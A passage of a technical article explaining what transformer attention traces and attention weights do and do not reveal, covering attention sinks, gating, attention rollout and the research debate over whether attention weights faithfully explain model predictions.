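Here bᵢ is the direction the layer uses to write token i into its memory, cₜ is the direction it uses to read at position t, and each a is the factor that scales the memory at one step. If the two directions have a dot product of 0.8 and the memory is scaled by 0.9 and then 0.5, the coefficient is 0.36. Unlike attention weights, these coefficients can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. The calculation is more complicated for the linear layers in Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 because they can also partly overwrite what they stored earlier.

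Researchers often leave linear layers out of the trace. *MemOnce* (2026), which proposes a memory system for language models, reports attention in Qwen3.5-4B for the full-attention layers only. It found that attention to the text containing the answer peaked in layers 20 to 24. This result doesn't show what the linear layers, which make up three quarters of the model, contributed.

### What averaging destroys

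Many charts of attention show averages because full traces are so large. In an invented example, head 1 copies only names at the position "her", and head 2 copies only verbs.

| | Weight on "Anna" | Weight on "thanked" |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, head 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Case A, head 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Case A, average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Case B, head 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Case B, head 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Case B, average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

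Attention averaged across the heads is the same in cases A and B. In case A, each head attends mainly to the word it can copy, so the name and the verb both reach "her" at 0.9 of full strength. In case B, each head attends mainly to a word it cannot copy, so both words reach "her" at only 0.1 of full strength.

Averaging attention over layers removes the order in which positions read from each other. If position 2 reads from position 1 in layer 3, and position 3 reads from position 2 in layer 7, information can travel from position 1 to position 3. If the two reads happen in the opposite order, it cannot travel that way, but the average is the same. Averaging over reading positions also hides brief events. A head that gives a name an attention weight of 0.9 at one position and zero at 99 others has an average of 0.009.

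*Learning how to Forget* (2026) describes a way to add up the attention each position receives without storing the attention matrix. This saves a great deal of memory, but the total does not show which positions the attention came from.

The blog post *X-raying a Transformer Forward Pass* illustrates the risk with a small Qwen2.5 model. It adds up the attention weights over all layers and heads for two prompts. The model wrongly began to answer "Yangon" to "The capital of Myanmar is", but continued the other prompt correctly. At the last position, the first token received 173 of about 312 units of attention for the Myanmar prompt and 166 for the other. The first token was probably acting as an attention sink, a position that receives much attention but provides little useful information.

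The author listed the positions where attention was expected, then blamed the error on attention to "unexpected" ones. But the 22 units on "Myanmar" were counted as unexpected, although the model needs that word to answer the question. The sums also cannot show which heads attended to that word or what they copied.

### Searching for patterns automatically

Researchers who do not want to average attention matrices need another way to examine thousands of them. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) describes AP-MAE, an image model trained for this purpose. It treats each head's matrix as a picture and learns to reconstruct it when half of its patches are hidden.

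The training data for AP-MAE came from three StarCoder2 models, which write program code. The researchers ran them on Java files cut to 256 tokens and collected 72 million patterns. At that length, a full trace of the largest model, which has 1,920 heads, takes only about 0.25 GB. A few tokens receive most of the attention in any head, and AP-MAE could not reconstruct the patterns properly until the researchers put the weights on a logarithmic scale.

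They then used AP-MAE to sort each head's patterns into groups across ten code-completion tasks and a test with random tokens. Some patterns were familiar, such as diagonal lines and vertical stripes. Others contained squares of various sizes, which the researchers had not seen described before. The squares did not appear with random tokens, so they may indicate meaningful computation.

Next, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the model's next token was correct, using only the group each head's pattern belonged to. Half of the samples were correct completions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 55% to 60% of the time for tasks such as variable names and text strings, and just over 70% for line endings in the largest model. The patterns therefore contain some information about errors, but not enough to rely on for most tasks.

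Katzy and colleagues also set the output of selected heads to zero. In the best case, this produced 271 more correct predictions out of 2,000 (13.6%). The researchers had chosen 1,000 of those cases because the model originally got them wrong, so the gain on ordinary code could be much smaller. In the tasks they describe in detail, removing 100 to 400 of the heads that mattered most to the classifier made performance collapse, while removing random heads caused a gradual decline. They present AP-MAE as a way to find heads that deserve closer study, since it identifies patterns without explaining them.

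### What even a full trace omits

A full trace does not include the value vectors. K2-Horizon's 36-billion-parameter model has several sets of value parameters, so even how it computes these vectors can differ between tokens. The trace also omits the feed-forward layers, where earlier research cited by Katzy and colleagues locates factual knowledge.

A trace also leaves out the original attention scores. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same weights as scores of 102, 101 and 100. A trace doesn't show which properties of "her" and "Anna" made the query and key match, either.

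Someone with the model's weights can recompute the attention weights, scores, values and feed-forward activations from the 2.1 GB of saved layer inputs. Finding out why a query matched a key takes further analysis, because both are lists of numbers.

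## What an attention weight measures

A word's effect on the model's answer depends on the attention weight on that word, the size of the vector that the head copies from its position, and how that vector changes the output, so the weight alone does not measure the word's importance.

### Weight, contribution and effect

A head's output at position i is the sum, over positions j, of the attention weight Aᵢⱼ times the transformed vector WₒWᵥxⱼ. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. The second contribution is more than five times as long, although a chart of the attention weights would show the first position dominating.

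Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone. They tested this by running 992 Wikipedia excerpts through BERT, an older Google model in which every position can attend to every other. Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads gave very large weights to punctuation and to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contributed little, because their transformed vectors were short before weighting. For the separator, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the transformed vector was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out.

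For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. In an average head, the lengths of the transformed vectors typically varied by about 22% around their mean, so weights in BERT are often a tolerable guide to how large the contributions from ordinary words are. But in the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones in BERT, a difference that does not appear in the weights.

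The model computes each token's score as the dot product of the final vector with a list of numbers for that token, here called its readout. A contribution therefore changes the score directly by its own dot product with the readout, so its length does not determine its effect either. The table extends the example with invented vectors.

| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
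| Transformed vector | (0.1, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Contribution | (0.09, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Length of contribution | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Change in the score of "brother", with readout (4, −3) | +0.36 | 0 |
| Change in the score of "sister", with readout (1, −2) | +0.09 | −0.5 |

Position B makes the longer contribution but has no direct effect on "brother", because its two entries cancel out in the dot product. It lowers the score of "sister", which an attention weight can't show because weights are never negative. The calculation leaves out indirect effects through later layers, which may amplify the contribution, cancel it or leave it unused. To measure the total effect, a researcher has to change the contribution and rerun the rest of the model.

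### Different weights, same output

Suppose a head attends to three positions with the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give an output of (0.5, 0.5), as do infinitely many others, such as (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The head appears to combine two words under the first set of weights and to copy a third word under the second, but everything after the head receives the same vector in both cases.

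In this example, the third value is the average of the other two. Brunner, Liu and colleagues showed in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that such coincidences are unavoidable in long texts. They call a head's attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Value vectors with d entries can point in at most d independent directions. When a text has more than d positions, some of its value vectors are therefore combinations of others, and weight can shift between them without changing the head's output.

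With n positions, there are at least n − d independent ways to make such a shift. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 removes at most one of them, which leaves at least n − d − 1. The weights must also stay positive, but softmax weights all start above zero, so a small enough shift keeps them positive. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vectors have 128 entries, so at the last position of an 8,192-token text, any head's weights could change in at least 8,063 independent ways without affecting its output. If almost all the weight is on one position, however, the possible shifts may be tiny.

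*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) proposes making the value vectors as long as the token vectors and adding the heads' outputs together instead of joining them end to end. In a model of Llama's dimensions, this would raise the limit from 128 tokens to 4,096. Brunner and colleagues leave the model unchanged and subtract the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output, calling the remainder effective attention. In the three-position example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both become (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

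In BERT, effective attention removed the peak on the separator token in the middle layers, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that this token contributes little. Effective weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, so they are not proportions. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) describes an alternative, "efficient attention", whose weights are still proportions.

A head's recorded weights are correct even if other weights would have given the same output, because the head used the recorded ones in that run. They also help predict how the output would respond if a change in the text altered the head's values. If the first value became (0, 0), a head with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) would output (0, 0.5), while a head with weights (0, 0, 1) would still output (0.5, 0.5).

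### Attention sinks

In many models, the first position receives the largest attention weights, whatever the text is about. It usually holds a special start-of-text token with no meaning of its own. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that this token received almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B. The share of heads that gave it an average weight above 0.8 was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter version, 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version.

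Attention sinks depend more on a token's position than on its meaning. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a lower threshold of 0.3 and found a sink in 99% of the heads of Llama 3 8B. When they fed the model random tokens, they still found a sink in 91% of heads.

The usual explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no earlier position holds anything relevant, so the weight has to go somewhere it does little harm. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, which gives it a high score, while its value vector is unusually short. The head can therefore attend heavily to the first token and add very little to the residual stream.

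Barbero and colleagues describe one such head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start-of-text token. Of the value vectors they plotted, the apostrophe's was the longest and the start-of-text token's was the shortest, so the head works roughly like an if-else statement that does nothing by default.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a task of this kind forces a sink to form. At a trigger token, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out the start-of-text token, and everywhere else it must output zero. A single-layer model can't give ordinary tokens much weight at the other positions, because their values would then have to be close to zero and the model couldn't compute their average at the trigger. Only the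 start-of-text token can have a value of zero without affecting the average, so it has to take nearly all the weight. In a model with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink in at least one layer, at some position. Ran-Milo also constructed a head without the softmax, whose weights need not add up to 1, that solved the task with no sink.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that changes to a model's design or training can suppress sinks without making it worse at predicting text. This is compatible with the proof, which covers a task where the output must be almost exactly zero at most positions. Ordinary text prediction may not require outputs that close to zero. Sun and colleagues also think that sinks bias some heads towards nearby words, in addition to switching heads off.

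Barbero and colleagues argue that large models need sinks to limit how much information positions exchange, since repeated mixing over many layers would otherwise make their vectors too similar. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread further through the model if they had removed the start-of-text token. This test may exaggerate the benefit of sinks, because removing the token can damage the model in other ways. In a small model trained with the token always first, removing it nearly eliminated the sink but also raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Their training experiments are better evidence. Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens formed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts formed many and had similar losses.

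A sink's contribution can matter even when it is small. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a head copies nearly the same information from its sinks at every position, so their contribution acts like a constant that the head adds regardless of the text. When the sink is a fixed start-of-text token in a causal model, this follows from the mask, which lets that token attend only to itself. Its vector is therefore the same in every run and cannot hold anything about the prompt, and only the amount of attention it receives can vary.

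Sinks at other positions can hold more information. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that also process images, notes that sinks form on image patches too. It cites an analysis according to which the sink contains global information that influences the output.

Researchers sometimes drop the first token from a chart and rescale the other weights, which can make an almost idle head appear to focus strongly on another token. Suppose a head gives 0.95 to the first token, 0.04 to "Anna" and 0.01 to "thanked". After rescaling, "Anna" has 0.8 and "thanked" has 0.2.

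### How recent models change the sink

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have a built-in alternative to the first token. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned number in the denominator of each head's softmax, which lets the head pay no attention to any token. It acts like the score of an extra position that has no value vector. In the worked example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials added up to 11.11. If the extra score is 2, the sum rises by 7.39 to 18.50, and the tokens' weights become 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. The remaining 0.40 goes to the extra position. The model discards this share without rescaling the rest, as *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, so the recorded weights on real tokens add up to 0.60.

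*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying ordinary softmax weights by one number between 0 and 1. Here that number is 11.11/18.50, or 0.60. The proportions between the tokens stay the same, and the total indicates how active the head is. A chart that rescales each row to add up to 1 would lose that total.

The extra position does not always replace the first token as the attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that gpt-oss-20b still had sinks on the first token. The paper suggests that the model keeps using the first token because the extra position has no value vector and cannot supply a constant contribution. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test of the same design, in which the extra position absorbed most of the sink attention in some heads, while the first token remained dominant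 in others. The final model omits the extra position.

Another approach adds a gate after the head mixes the values. The gate multiplies the result by numbers that depend on the current token, and can bring it close to zero. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with such gates had no attention sink. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* That paper did not find this effect in models of about one million parameters, so it may depend on scale. Kimi K3's full-attention layers have gates like these.

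A trace of a gated model can be just as misleading as one of a model with sinks, even though it looks cleaner. If a head gives "Anna" a weight of 0.67 and the gate then multiplies the result by 0.02, almost nothing from "Anna" reaches the residual stream through that head. Researchers can recognise an inactive head in a model with sinks by its large weight on the first token, but to find one in a gated model they also have to record the gate values.

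### Mixing across layers

After the first layer, the vector at a position can contain information from other positions, as "her" did from "Anna" in the worked example. Suppose a head in a later layer attends from "brother" to "her" with a weight of 0.8. The head might copy information about the pronoun itself or information that came from "Anna", and the weight would be 0.8 in either case.

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT by calculating how strongly each vector responds to small changes in each input token. After the first layer, the token at a vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector's total response. This share fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the twelfth and last, where a token from another position had the largest influence on 30% of vectors.

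A simple learned transformation could still identify the original token from 93% of last-layer vectors, when choosing among the tokens of the same text. A position's vector can therefore contain enough information to identify its original word even when most of the influences on it come from other positions. There is some basis for treating a late-layer position as its original word, but the head may be using other information stored there.

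Sensitivity to small changes is only one way to measure mixing. Goro Kobayashi and others later also accounted for the residual connection, which passes each position's vector on unchanged, and layer normalisation, which rescales it. They found that in models like BERT, attention between tokens had less impact on the vectors than researchers had assumed.

In *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, queelius uses a small experiment to show how mixing can hide a computation that works almost perfectly. A toy model had to look up one bit in a memory, given its address. Changing the correct memory cell changed the output about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for any other cell. With a small memory, the lookup was clearly visible in the attention weights. With a larger one, the final position's attention barely concentrated on the correct cell for most addresses. Other tests showed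 the bit moving towards the final position over several layers.

### Attention rollout and where it fails

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to account for mixing by following the weights back to the original tokens. Their method, attention rollout, first averages the attention matrices of all heads in a layer. It then mixes this average, A, with the identity matrix, I, which represents the residual connection:

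Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

Multiplying these matrices across layers gives each original token a share in each final position. In a two-layer model, for example, position 2 might give a weight of 0.6 to position 1 in the first layer, and position 3 might give 0.8 to position 2 in the second. Each position gives all its remaining attention to itself. Halving the two weights gives 0.3 and 0.4, so rollout assigns position 1 a share of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 in position 3, although position 3 never attended to position 1. When several routes connect two positions, rollout adds their products.

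Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow through the pipes. A single route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, which in this example has a capacity of 0.3.

They tested both methods on a six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They estimated each token's importance in two ways: by replacing the token with an "unknown" token and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer, and by using gradients. They also tested DistilBERT, a version of BERT, on a sentiment task. The table gives the rank correlations for the last layer.

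| Model and measure of importance | Raw weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb model, replacing tokens | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb model, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Rollout was a large improvement on one measure in a small model, but nearly useless on DistilBERT. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that the tests had no standard of relevance independent of the model. But a measure based on the model's own behaviour seems appropriate for finding out what the model computed, and the weak DistilBERT result is the more serious problem.

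The difficulty arises partly because rollout uses only the attention weights, so it would trace most of the output in the earlier table to position A, even though A contributed very little. Rollout also loses information by averaging the heads, and it ignores the feed-forward layers.

The equal split between attention and the residual connection is also arbitrary. Sun and colleagues found that one or two early layers create a few extremely large entries in the hidden states of certain tokens, often the ones that become sinks. Later layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those entries, so nearly all of their size comes through the residual connection.

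Sinks cause a problem for rollout in causal models. Abnar and Zuidema developed rollout for models without a causal mask, and warned that a mask would bias it towards early tokens. If every later position gives the first token a weight of 0.8 in every layer, rollout halves that weight to 0.4, so each layer moves 40% of the share still on later tokens to the first token. None of it moves back, because the first token can attend only to itself. After ten layers, rollout assigns 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%, of every later position to the first token, which may have contributed almost nothing.

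Many new models don't meet rollout's assumptions. Rollout requires an attention matrix from every layer, but three out of four layers in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) use linear attention, as in Kimi K3. Rollout's fixed half-and-half rule also doesn't describe the residual streams in Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4. In Kimi K3, layers can draw on the outputs of earlier layers in varying proportions instead of reading one running sum. DeepSeek (2026) widened the residual stream in DeepSeek-V4 into several parallel streams, which the model mixes at every layer.

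### What an attention trace can and cannot establish

For layers with ordinary softmax attention, a complete trace establishes:

- Which positions each head could copy from at each step. A head copies nothing directly from a position with zero weight.
- In what proportions the head mixed the transformed vectors from those positions, before any gate.
- In what order the heads read from different positions, and so which routes information could have taken between them. If some layers lack attention weights, the list of routes is incomplete.

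A trace alone does not establish:

- What information the attended position held, or which part of it the head copied. By a late layer, this may have little to do with the word at that position.
- How large the contribution was.
- Whether the contribution raised or lowered the score of a given token.
- Whether later layers used the contribution, ignored it or cancelled it.
- What the feed-forward layers computed within a position, before or after the head read from it.

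## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

People often present attention weights as an explanation by colouring each word according to its weight. If a model classifies a film review as negative and "waste" has the darkest colour, readers will probably conclude that this word led to the classification. In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether such heat maps justify that conclusion. They mostly tested text classifiers much smaller than today's language models.

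### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, imagine a system that forecasts rain and explains that the god of thunder is angry. Few people would find this plausible, but if the system does make its forecasts that way, the explanation is faithful and the designers need to know about it.

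The opposite case, a convincing explanation that misstates what the model relied on, can do more harm. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation highlights earlier convictions but the model relied on words that reveal the defendant's race, the judge would have no reason to distrust it.

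Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot test whether an explanation is faithful, because people who already understood the model would not need an explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. In one of their examples, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users could learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights do not reflect how it made its predictions.

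### Jain and Wallace's argument

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set off the dispute with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. If attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should agree with other measures of how important each word is.
2. If they explain predictions faithfully, very different weights should also lead to different predictions.
3. In experiments, neither was consistently true.
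4. Attention weights therefore do not explain predictions faithfully.

Most of Jain and Wallace's models were BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions and carries information from word to word. A single attention layer then combined the resulting vectors into one, which the model used to make its prediction. For comparison, they also trained simpler models that processed each word separately before the attention layer. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about a text.

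They measured a word's importance by the gradient, which is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word, and separately by deleting the word and recording how much the prediction changed. They then compared each ranking of the words with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. A τ of 0.4 means that, ties aside, 70% of word pairs are in the same order in both rankings. Where the table gives two numbers, they are the averages for texts in each of the two predicted classes.

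| Task | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, deleting words | Words processed separately, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change a model's prediction. They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and left the rest of the model unchanged. The typical change in the prediction was often small, even when one word had originally received a large weight.

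They also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own while keeping the prediction almost the same, within 0.01 for classification tasks. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. For many texts, they found alternatives near this maximum. In one negative film review, the model's attention was mainly on "waste". Moving it to "was" left the output at 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

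The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the model predicted diabetes, using different attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes were strong evidence for the diagnosis.

### How well the premises hold up

Comparing attention with gradients and deletions only makes sense if those measures are themselves reasonable. Jain and Wallace point out that the two agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either, though they do not treat either measure as the truth. They also acknowledge that Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, so the order of many unimportant words could lower it. But that should have affected the agreement between gradients and deletions too, and it would not explain why attention agreed with them so much better in the simpler models. Attention might still agree with the other measures on the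 few most important words, which τ would not reveal.

The simpler models suggest that the problem comes from the BiLSTM, which mixes information between positions before the attention layer. A weight on the vector at "movie" is therefore not a weight on that word alone, although a heat map shows it as one. This makes the low correlations stronger evidence against heat maps over words than against attention weights as a record of which vectors the model mixed.

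The premise that very different weights should change the prediction is weaker. In a classifier with two classes, the model converts the mixed vector into one score, which (apart from any constant) is

s = Σₜ αₜ sₜ

Here αₜ is the attention weight on position t, and sₜ is the score that position would produce alone. Any weights that give the same weighted average of these scores give the same prediction. The average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so weights that must add up to 1 and keep the score fixed can still vary in 177 independent ways. This allows more freedom than the non-uniqueness example in the previous section, where a head's whole output had to stay the same.

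The tolerance of 0.01 adds to this freedom. A review with a 99.9% probability of being positive has a score of about 6.9, which can fall to 4.5 before the probability drops by 0.01. An unchanged prediction may therefore reflect how simple the output is more than whether the model used its attention weights.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. They argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so another possible explanation doesn't make it false. For example, if a review contains both "brilliant" and "moving", either word might be enough for a positive verdict, but the model may still have relied on only one.

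They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, after training. The part of the model that computes attention weights learns together with the rest, and nobody had shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on similar BiLSTM classifiers to examine this.

One test forced the model to give every position equal weight. This hardly reduced performance on the two news tasks, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those tasks, reasoning that attention weights cannot explain much if the model does not need attention. One of the two was 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace had found the weakest correlations.

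Another test measured how much attention weights vary when nobody tries to change them, by training the same model eight times from different random starting points. The weights were surprisingly stable for SST, a set of short film-review sentences. They varied a lot for texts without a diabetes diagnosis, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found on those texts less striking. But that variation can also count against attention as an explanation, since equally good models evidently attended to different words.

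Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained an adversary, a complete model that had to imitate the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. It minimised

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the weights. Such models existed. On IMDb, one adversary's weights had an average divergence of 0.405 from the original's, while its predictions differed by only 0.014. But the weights could not change as much at the same cost in accuracy as Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested.

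In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They gave the weights to a simple model that processed each word separately and had to use them as its own attention weights. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM with its own attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
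| BiLSTM with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned itself, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. The adversary's weights did much worse on three of the four tasks. The diabetes result is less convincing than the other two because the adversary itself scored only 0.690 at that setting of λ.

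Usefulness is not the same as faithfulness, though. An adversarial model could move information about "brilliant" to the position of "the" and then attend to "the". Its weights would be useless to a model that processes each word separately, but they would still show which position the adversarial model got its information from.

Using the trained adversaries as counterexamples raises a similar difficulty. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that it assumes two models with the same predictions compute them in the same way. This seems doubtful, since two programs can produce the same results by different methods. If the adversary and the original compute their predictions differently, each set of attention weights could be faithful to its own model.

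### Jain and Wallace's response

In their revised paper, Jain and Wallace concede that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their altered weights. They would still want a model to highlight every plausible explanation, but accept that others may be satisfied with one sufficient explanation.

*Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, a later joint talk (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), summarises Jain's fuller reply. Jain agreed that researchers should study the attention model as a whole rather than a single heat map, but asked why they then show heat maps for a handful of examples. Jain also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention reveals which one the model used.

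The four tests show that trained weights are not arbitrary, but they don't establish whether the words with high weights caused a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that earlier work had largely left this causal question open. By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in BiLSTM-like models can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions that depend on the dataset and model.

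### Removing the items with the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights identify the most important vectors entering the attention layer. The test doesn't require tracing a vector back to particular words, so it works even when vectors mix information from several words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran the last part of the model. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted ratings for reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp.

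Serrano and Smith found that removing the item with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in models that attended to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of documents. They think this is partly because several sentences can each be enough to identify the class.

They therefore removed items one after another until the prediction changed, and compared different orders of removal. To see why the order matters, suppose a model calls a film review positive if the weighted average of its sentence scores is above zero.

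| Sentence | Attention weight | Score | Average after removing only this sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting was wooden. | 0.6 | −1 | 2.75 |
| I loved the story. | 0.3 | +4 | −1 |
| The ending dragged. | 0.1 | −1 | 0.67 |

The average starts at 0.5, so the prediction is positive. Removing sentences in order of attention weight starts with the one about the wooden acting, which makes the result more positive, and the prediction changes only after a second sentence is removed. Ranking the sentences by gradient, which measures how the output responds to a change in each weight, puts "I loved the story" first, and removing that sentence alone changes the prediction.

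Serrano and Smith found this pattern in real classifiers. Whenever a model mixed information between positions before the attention layer, the gradient order was faster than the attention order in at least 1.6 times as many documents as it was slower. This counts against attention even if the gradient order isn't the best possible one, because the gradient order often gives a smaller set of items that changes the prediction.

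When a model did not mix information between words before the attention layer, attention weights were about as good as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's results for models that processed words separately. Combining attention weights with gradients was still often more efficient. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer of each classifier, and did not test models with several attention heads.

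### Measuring relevance directly

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) see no good reason to use attention to find out which input words mattered to a prediction. Saliency methods exist for this purpose and estimate how much each input word contributed to the output. They usually account for the whole path from the word to the output, whereas attention weights describe one point in the computation. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

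A common saliency method multiplies the gradient by the word's input vector, because the gradient alone measures only how sensitive the output is to the input. If an output is 4 times some input value, its sensitivity to that value is always 4, but the value contributes 8 when it is 2 and nothing when it is 0. The calculation needs one backward pass through the model, so it takes little more computation than reading the attention weights.

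Saliency methods have faults too. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. A separate score for each word also cannot show how "not" and "bad" combine in "not bad". Bastings and Filippova object to using attention to explain predictions, but they consider it reasonable to study what attention heads do inside a model.

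### When a highly weighted item counts against the prediction

In the invented review, the sentence about wooden acting had the highest weight but made a positive verdict less likely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They removed the item with the highest weight and checked whether the model became more confident in its original prediction. If it did, the item had counted against the prediction, and they recorded a violation. They averaged over three ways of removing an item to reduce the effect of unnatural inputs.

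The table shows the share of violations when items are ranked by attention alone and when they are ranked by attention combined with the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight.

| Explanation | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
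| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Attention weights are never negative, but that is only part of the problem. Multiplying them by the size of the gradient also gives scores that are never negative, yet this reduced violations on every task. Attention alone must therefore often have ranked the wrong item first.

The test ignores the size of an effect, so a rise in confidence of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.5, and some of the violations may be trivial. The success of attention multiplied by gradients is also partly expected, because a gradient predicts whether a small change will raise or lower the output. Even so, the darkest item in the heat map counts against the prediction in about three cases out of ten, which makes the map a poor guide to the reasons for the prediction.

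### What carries over to large language models

A high attention weight does not establish importance in larger models either, because the weight still leaves out what a head copies and what effect that has. Liu and colleagues found that violations generally increased as they added layers to their classifiers.

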